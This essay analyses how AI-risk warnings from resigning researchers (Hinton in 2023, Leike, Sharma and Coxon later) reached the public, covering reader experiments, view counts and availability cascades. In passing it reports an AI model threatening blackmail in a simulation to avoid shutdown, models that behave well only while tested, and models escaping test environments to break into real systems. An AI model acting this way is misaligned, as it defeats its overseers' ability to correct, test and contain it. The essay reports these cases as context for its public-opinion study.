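In April 2023, shortly before Hinton resigned, the Existential Risk Observatory tested a Fox News article about his "not inconceivable" remark to CBS. It recruited 350 Americans, gave the article to one group of 50 and a different news item about AI to each of the other groups, and asked everyone the same questions before and after. The table shows the share of participants who became more aware of AI as a possible cause of extinction, followed by the average changes in their estimate of the risk and in their concern.

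| News item | Became more aware | Rise in estimated chance of extinction | Rise in concern, on a scale of 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on how to stop AI going rogue | 52% | About 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on pausing AI experiments | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, the psychologist Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Time, Yudkowsky's essay | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
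| Time, Barten and Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | No figure given | About 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News video, on the White House's response | About 30% | About 8 points | 0.7 |
| Fox News article, on Hinton | About 30% | About 4 points | 0.9 |

The Fox News article about Hinton ranked at or near the bottom on every measure. Yudkowsky, an outsider to the field, raised readers' estimates of the risk by nearly three times as much. This counts against the idea that a "godfather" is bound to be persuasive, but it isn't strong evidence against Hinton, because only 55 percent of the article's readers had some trust in Fox News, while more than 80 percent trusted the outlet in the groups for The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time. The Fox video, which had nothing to do with Hinton's reputation, also did badly on awareness and concern.

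The items also differed in length and format, and the Observatory found that longer articles tended to raise awareness more. The warnings differed in content too, with Yudkowsky's far more drastic than Hinton's. With only 50 people in each group, a gap as large as the one between 30 and 48 percent could arise by chance about one time in sixteen.

The Observatory describes no control group of people who answered the questions twice without reading about AI in between. Participants who have just read about AI and then see the same question about extinction can guess what the researchers are interested in, and some will change their answers to match. This may account for part of every rise in the table. It affects comparisons between the articles less, because all the groups had the same hint.

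Hinton was still at Google at the time of the test, so it can't show whether his resignation made a warning more persuasive. A few weeks later, another group could have read a Fox News article of similar length about his resignation for comparison.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used the Times article itself, but for a different purpose. The study tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as writing that a model "thinks", changes readers' opinions of it. Such language made little or no immediate difference. To check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, the researchers gave a separate group three alarming texts, which they called "Doomsday".

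The packet contained extracts from an overview of catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, Metz's Times article, and a report by Anthropic. Anthropic's report described a simulation in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless he cancelled plans to shut it down. The extract from Metz's article kept Hinton's resignation, his regret and the ending about Oppenheimer. It left out Google's response and the experts who called the threat hypothetical, so the packet's readers got a more one-sided story than the newspaper's readers did.

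The participants also read it more carefully than most people read a newspaper. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. One question was about how Hinton consoled himself over his part in developing AI, so participants had a reason to notice his "normal excuse". After the exclusions, 97 people remained in the Doomsday group.

Their average rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale, where a lower number is less favourable. Their confidence that testing can make AI safe fell from 2.17 to 1.85, although the questions about testing differed before and after. Both ratings rose slightly in the four groups that read neutral explanations of AI. The packet lowered each rating by about half a point relative to the average of those groups. That is a large change for one sitting, and it suggests that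 articles about AI's dangers can shift readers' views.

But nobody read Metz's article alone, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to it. The fall in confidence about testing probably had more to do with the other two texts, since the extract from the Times doesn't discuss testing. The Center for AI Safety warns that an AI system might behave well during a safety test and differently afterwards, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. The Times extract does discuss jobs, but the packet had little or no effect on whether people expected AI to replace human workers. That result isn't conclusive either, because many of the questions were about doctors and teachers, and Metz had mentioned paralegals and translators.

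The questions about losing control of AI were closest to Hinton's main concern. The second set of statements was more extreme than the first and included one that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced systems off. Agreement fell in all five groups, by 0.29 to 0.75 in the neutral groups but by only 0.14 in the Doomsday group, from 3.21 to 3.07. The Doomsday packet may therefore have made people more worried about losing control than they would otherwise have been. Hou and colleagues did not test this comparison between groups, and judged the change within the Doomsday group inconclusive.

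The participants read the packet between January and May 2026, when almost nine in ten people in the whole study had used a chatbot. By then Hinton had won a Nobel Prize and had been warning about AI for three years. A reader who first heard of him in May 2023 might have reacted more strongly, or found the subject too strange to take seriously.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compared the same warning about AI with and without the resignation, or with and without the regret. A researcher could do this by randomly assigning readers to one of four versions of a news article in which a scientist warns about AI. The versions would differ only in whether the scientist keeps his job or leaves it in order to speak, and in whether the article includes a sentence about his regret.

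Two more groups would be useful. One would read about an unrelated subject, to show how much people's answers change when they see the same questions twice. The other would learn that the scientist had resigned at 75, when he had been planning to retire. If readers reason like the careful listener in the worked example, this version should persuade them less than the one where he appears to sacrifice a career.

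The scientist would probably have to be fictional, because many people now know Hinton's story and would remember the resignation while reading the version without it. The results would then apply to an ordinary expert but might not hold for a famous one. After reading, participants would estimate the danger, say which policies they supported, and rate the scientist's honesty, his expertise and the strength of his arguments. They would answer the same questions a month later, in case the speaker's effect faded as it did for Hovland and Weiss. The researcher should also ask participants whether the scientist had resigned, since so many of Lynas's viewers were wrong about whether he had changed his mind.

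The experiment would have to be large. If the resignation had an effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation, as the second Lynas video did, the researcher would need roughly 1,600 people on each side of the comparison for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Four groups of 800 would be enough to test both resignation and regret, because each participant would count towards both comparisons. The Observatory's groups of 50 could have detected only a much larger effect.

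Everyone in such an experiment has to read the article, but newspaper readers can skip it. The researcher could therefore first show participants a page of headlines and record which stories they open. Suppose three times as many people opened the story when it was about a resignation, but readers became equally worried whether or not the scientist had resigned. The resignation would then have tripled the number of worried readers without making the warning more convincing.

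## What do later resignations over AI safety show about why Hinton was heard?

Researchers have continued to resign from AI companies and issue warnings since Hinton left Google. *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»* (Nikitas, 2026), a HuffPost Greece article from September 2026, lists nine of them besides Jacob Coxon, its main subject. These departures are the closest parallels to Hinton's because each involved an insider who resigned and gave a warning, but the responses varied greatly. The most useful comparisons are Jan Leike, Mrinank Sharma and Coxon.

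### A manager, a poet and a newcomer

Leike led OpenAI's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and ran its "Superalignment" team with Hinton's former student Sutskever. Time had named him one of the 100 most influential people in AI, according to Fast Company Middle East. He left within hours of Sutskever in May 2024, and on 17 May he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quote him as saying that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time.

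Leike's complaint was about how OpenAI was run. In the posts that reporters quoted, he expressed no regret about his own work, and he ended by telling OpenAI's staff that he was counting on them to change the culture. Newsrooms did cover him, and an Associated Press story ran in the Philippines as Manila Bulletin's *A former OpenAI leader says safety has 'taken a backseat'* (2024). But OpenAI's board had dismissed and reinstated Altman only six months earlier, and Lichtenberg thinks much of the public saw the departures as another episode in an internal corporate story. Sutskever's farewell message can't have helped Leike, since Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI.

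Sharma led the safeguards research team at Anthropic, where he had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on chatbots' tendency to flatter their users. He resigned on 9 February 2026 in a letter to colleagues that he also posted on X. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) prints it in full. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril, "not just from AI, or bioweapons", but from a series of connected crises. He said, without giving an example, that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He thanked his colleagues and said he was proud of his recent projects and hoped to take a degree in poetry.

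Sharma's letter had footnotes and ended with a poem. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* called it one of the wackiest letters its readers would ever see. The South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) described it more kindly, as a moral resignation that lamented without accusing. Both descriptions suggest that the letter was hard to report because journalists could not learn from it what Anthropic had done wrong or what Sharma thought AI would do to anyone.

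Coxon had much less standing than either of them. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a vast amount of text. He had spent most of the previous three years at OpenAI. On Tuesday 8 September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and published seven posts on X, accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and that executives admitted their fear in private but used more sensible-sounding words with the press.

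In the posts that reporters quoted, Coxon didn't apologise for his own three years of work. He asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). That is close to the "normal excuse" with which Hinton had consoled himself in 2023, but Coxon was urging people to stop using it.

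Several colleagues agreed with Coxon the same night. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees were more concerned. Five days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a personal technology blog (paddo, 2026).

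### What a hundred million views means

Lichtenberg reports 6.1 million views for Leike's post, roughly 1 million for Sharma's and more than 100 million for Coxon's. Other sources support the figure for Coxon's post. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) put the count at over 115 million on Wednesday 9 September, Forlini (2026) at over 150 million on Thursday afternoon, and paddo at 169 million by Sunday.

Sharma's figure is less reliable because it covers only his first 48 hours. An anonymous blog post, *The Poet Who Saw Mythos First*, mentions that fifteen million people saw a thread in which he answered a question three days after resigning. The post is mostly speculation about his motives, and it isn't clear that the thread was the one with his letter. If the number is for the letter, Sharma had more views than Leike. The fairest comparison uses equal periods. Forlini's figure also dates from less than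 48 hours after Coxon's post, so in about two days Coxon had some 150 times as many views as Sharma. The gap in reposts, which take a deliberate click, is smaller. Sharma had about 5,000 in two days and Coxon had 164,000 in five, or 33 times as many.

A post's view count can exceed the number of people who saw it, but reporters often treat the two as the same. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote for the Associated Press that Coxon's posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight". X's *About view counts* explains that a person who looks at a post on the web and then on a phone counts as two views, and that authors' views of their own posts also count. If each person saw Coxon's post four times (an invented figure), 169 million views would come from about 42 million people.

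The figures are even harder to compare with the reach of a newspaper story. X counts a view whenever a post appears on somebody's screen, even if they don't read it, whereas Times readers had to open Metz's article. Many more people heard about Hinton from the BBC, television or rewrites of the story on other sites, and nobody has added them up. X's total also leaves out people who came across Coxon's words in posts embedded on other websites.

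Likes and shares allow a rough comparison. NewsWhip counted more than 88,000 engagements with Metz's article in its first month, while Coxon's first post had about 950,000 likes and reposts after five days, nearly eleven times as many. The comparison is imperfect because one count is for a link to an article and the other is for a short post that people could approve of without leaving the page. Coxon certainly had a much larger response on X than Leike or Sharma. It is unknown whether more people heard of him in September 2026 than heard of Hinton in May 2023.

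### Why did Coxon's post spread?

Lichtenberg's main explanation is public hostility to data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Three separate trackers showed American opinion turning against them in February and March 2026. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 percent of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about electricity prices. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of the year. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had both welcomed the industry, then moved to pause or restrict construction. People who already resented AI companies would have been more willing to believe and pass on an insider's accusation against them.

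Sharma's resignation counts somewhat against this. He left just as opinion was turning, at what Lichtenberg concedes was "almost exactly the inflection point", yet his letter spread far less widely than Coxon's post. This is weak evidence, because the letter was so vague and the anger had seven more months to grow before Coxon posted. A bigger problem is that people who fear higher electricity bills may not care about superintelligence. Surveys about data centres can't show that the people who shared Coxon's post opposed the centres.

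Coxon gave a different explanation, telling Wired that it was "basically a question of timing", according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. He pointed to recent cases of AI systems escaping from the closed environments in which companies test them. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken into real computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July, more than 1,000 employees of the leading companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow development deliberately. By September 2026, the companies themselves had reported machines getting around their restrictions, something readers in 2023 had to imagine.

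Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, makes a similar case. He compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and writes that the ground dried out in 2026. Besides the Hugging Face attack, he mentions OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. OpenAI announced that result on the day Coxon resigned, so it had little time to contribute to the change, though it may have put AI in people's minds that evening. Lambert considers the probability of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, so he can hardly attribute the response to the strength of the warning. He says instead that fear sells.

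For paddo, the colleagues' replies were decisive. When the company's head of alignment science endorses a resigner's claim and attaches a number to it, readers learn something about what the whole company believes, not only the person who quit. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) treated the story that way, opening with three researchers who had gone public rather than one who had quit. The replies explain the news coverage well, but it is less certain that they caused the first surge on X. People may have noticed Hubinger's reply only because Coxon's post was already spreading. Hourly counts could help show which came first, but no one seems to have published them.

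Politicians of both parties reacted within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, who usually votes with the Democrats, was working on a bill to pause AI development. According to paddo, Sanders had already been drafting the bill. The politicians' reactions may have prolonged the attention but probably didn't start it, since the post had passed 100 million views in roughly a day. Conservatives also didn't all react the same way. Bolt (2026), in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, told readers of the conservative site Townhall that the story had become a lot more complicated.

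Luck and some outside help may also explain part of the response. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, and three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. Lambert suspects that Coxon had asked safety campaigners to amplify it. On the same day, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over similar worries, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast. Lambert doesn't think this was a political campaign, and he stresses that nobody involved, including Coxon, expected such a large response. Hinton had also arranged interviews before his news broke, so this kind of planning was not new in 2026.

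### How a warning can snowball

Small accidents matter more when attention attracts more attention. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how this can happen with beliefs about danger. It starts from the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Someone who has just read about a plane crash, for instance, will usually overestimate the danger of flying.

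An availability cascade begins when a striking event leads some people to say publicly that a danger is serious. Others, who know little about the subject, take those statements as evidence and adopt the belief, which Kuran and Sunstein call an informational cascade. In a reputational cascade, people who may privately doubt the belief repeat it, or at least keep quiet, because they want approval or fear criticism. Through both groups, the danger comes up more often in conversation and in the news, which makes it easier to call to mind. It then seems more likely, and still more people begin to talk about it. Activists who understand the process can try to start it on purpose by drawing attention to a vivid case.

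The number of people who hold a belief can be misleading evidence for it. Suppose people decide in turn whether a technology is dangerous. They start with no opinion either way, and each has a private hint that is right two times in three. Each hears what earlier speakers said but not what their hints were. The first two have hints of danger and say so. The third has a hint of safety, but two hints outweigh one, so she also says "dangerous". Everyone after her is in the same position. A hundred people may all end up agreeing, but their agreement contains only the information in the first two hints, which makes danger 80 percent likely, so a newspaper would be badly wrong to report a hundred independent judgements.

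True beliefs can spread this way too, because once the third person starts copying, the rest copy just as readily whether the first two were right or wrong. In the example, a true warning is more likely to get started, because two correct hints in a row are four times as likely as two mistaken ones. Kuran and Sunstein add that such campaigns often do good by forcing people to discuss a long-neglected problem, though they can also produce wasteful laws and needless fear. Lichtenberg is right that the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was more credible than Sharma or Hinton.

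Hubinger and Marks fit the model less well than the people who reposted them, because they knew Anthropic's research themselves and weren't simply copying Coxon. paddo describes their case as a "preference cascade", in which people reveal beliefs they already held once it feels safe to do so. Still, they may not have formed their opinions independently. Kuran and Sunstein note that a cascade can stay within one group, and Lambert describes staff at the leading laboratories, Anthropic above all, as out of touch and working with a "religious energy". If he is right, agreement among three researchers from one company is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers.

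### Back to May 2023

The table sets the later departures beside Hinton's.

| | Hinton, 2023 | Leike, 2024 | Sharma, 2026 | Coxon, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Google vice president and pioneer of the field | Head of alignment at OpenAI | Head of safeguards research at Anthropic | Pretraining researcher at Anthropic |
| Main message | Machines may take control | OpenAI puts products before safety | The world faces many crises at once | Companies are risking everyone's lives |
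| Regret | "A part of him", in Metz's paraphrase | None quoted | None; he was proud of his work | None quoted |
| Colleagues' response | Thanks, but no comment on the warning | Mostly silence, according to paddo | Mostly silence, according to paddo | Public agreement the same night |
| Setting | Five months of chatbot news | Aftermath of Altman's dismissal | Opinion on data centres beginning to turn | AI systems had escaped from tests |

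No two columns differ in only one row, so comparing the cases can't isolate a cause. They do show that a warning can draw a huge response without a famous source, since Coxon was so little known that his Wikipedia article dates from the day after he resigned. Hinton may still have needed his fame in 2023. No AI system had yet attacked a real company and no colleague had stepped forward to agree, so editors needed some other reason to take the warning seriously, and "godfather of AI" gave them one. For Coxon, Anthropic's name and Hubinger's reply may have served the same purpose.

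Regret seems to have been unnecessary too. Much of Hinton's appeal to newspapers lay in the story of a man turning against his life's work, but Coxon had no comparable career to regret. His financial sacrifice can't explain much of the early response either. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he kept his stake in OpenAI. Giving up the shares resembles what economists call a costly signal, but most of his audience can't have known about it, because the post had more than 115 million views by the time the interview appeared.

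The resignations of Leike and Sharma show that resigning with a warning isn't enough to be heard. Both outranked Coxon and, unlike him, worked on safety. Leike accused one company of having the wrong priorities, while Coxon said that AI could kill everyone within four years. So although Lichtenberg calls their posts "nearly identical", the difference in response doesn't have to come from their circumstances. Hinton's message in the Times was milder than Coxon's, but within a day he was stating it much more plainly on television. A reader could repeat Hinton's or Coxon's warning to a friend in one sentence, but not Sharma's.

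Lichtenberg also argues that Hinton had no public backlash to build on, so his warning "had to work entirely on its own persuasive merits". The claim about backlash is largely right, since data centres were not yet a political issue and had met nothing like the organised local opposition of 2026. But many people were already uneasy, as the Monmouth poll had found that January, and the pause letter had expressed their worry publicly five weeks before Hinton left.

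The second half doesn't follow. When Hinton left Google, chatbots were the most talked-about new technology in years, and newsrooms were looking for AI stories every day. Curiosity about chatbots could draw attention to a warning just as effectively as anger at data centres could. If Lichtenberg is right that there was no backlash in 2023, Hinton's case shows that a warning can attract wide attention without one, which suggests that hostility to data centres helped Coxon but wasn't necessary.

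Hinton's warning also faded more than his fame would suggest. Two days after Coxon's posts, the commentator Doyle wrote in *Will AI kill us all?* (2026) that perhaps the biggest surprise was how few people had already known about such fears. Hinton had been describing them to interviewers for more than three years, but they were apparently news to much of Coxon's audience.
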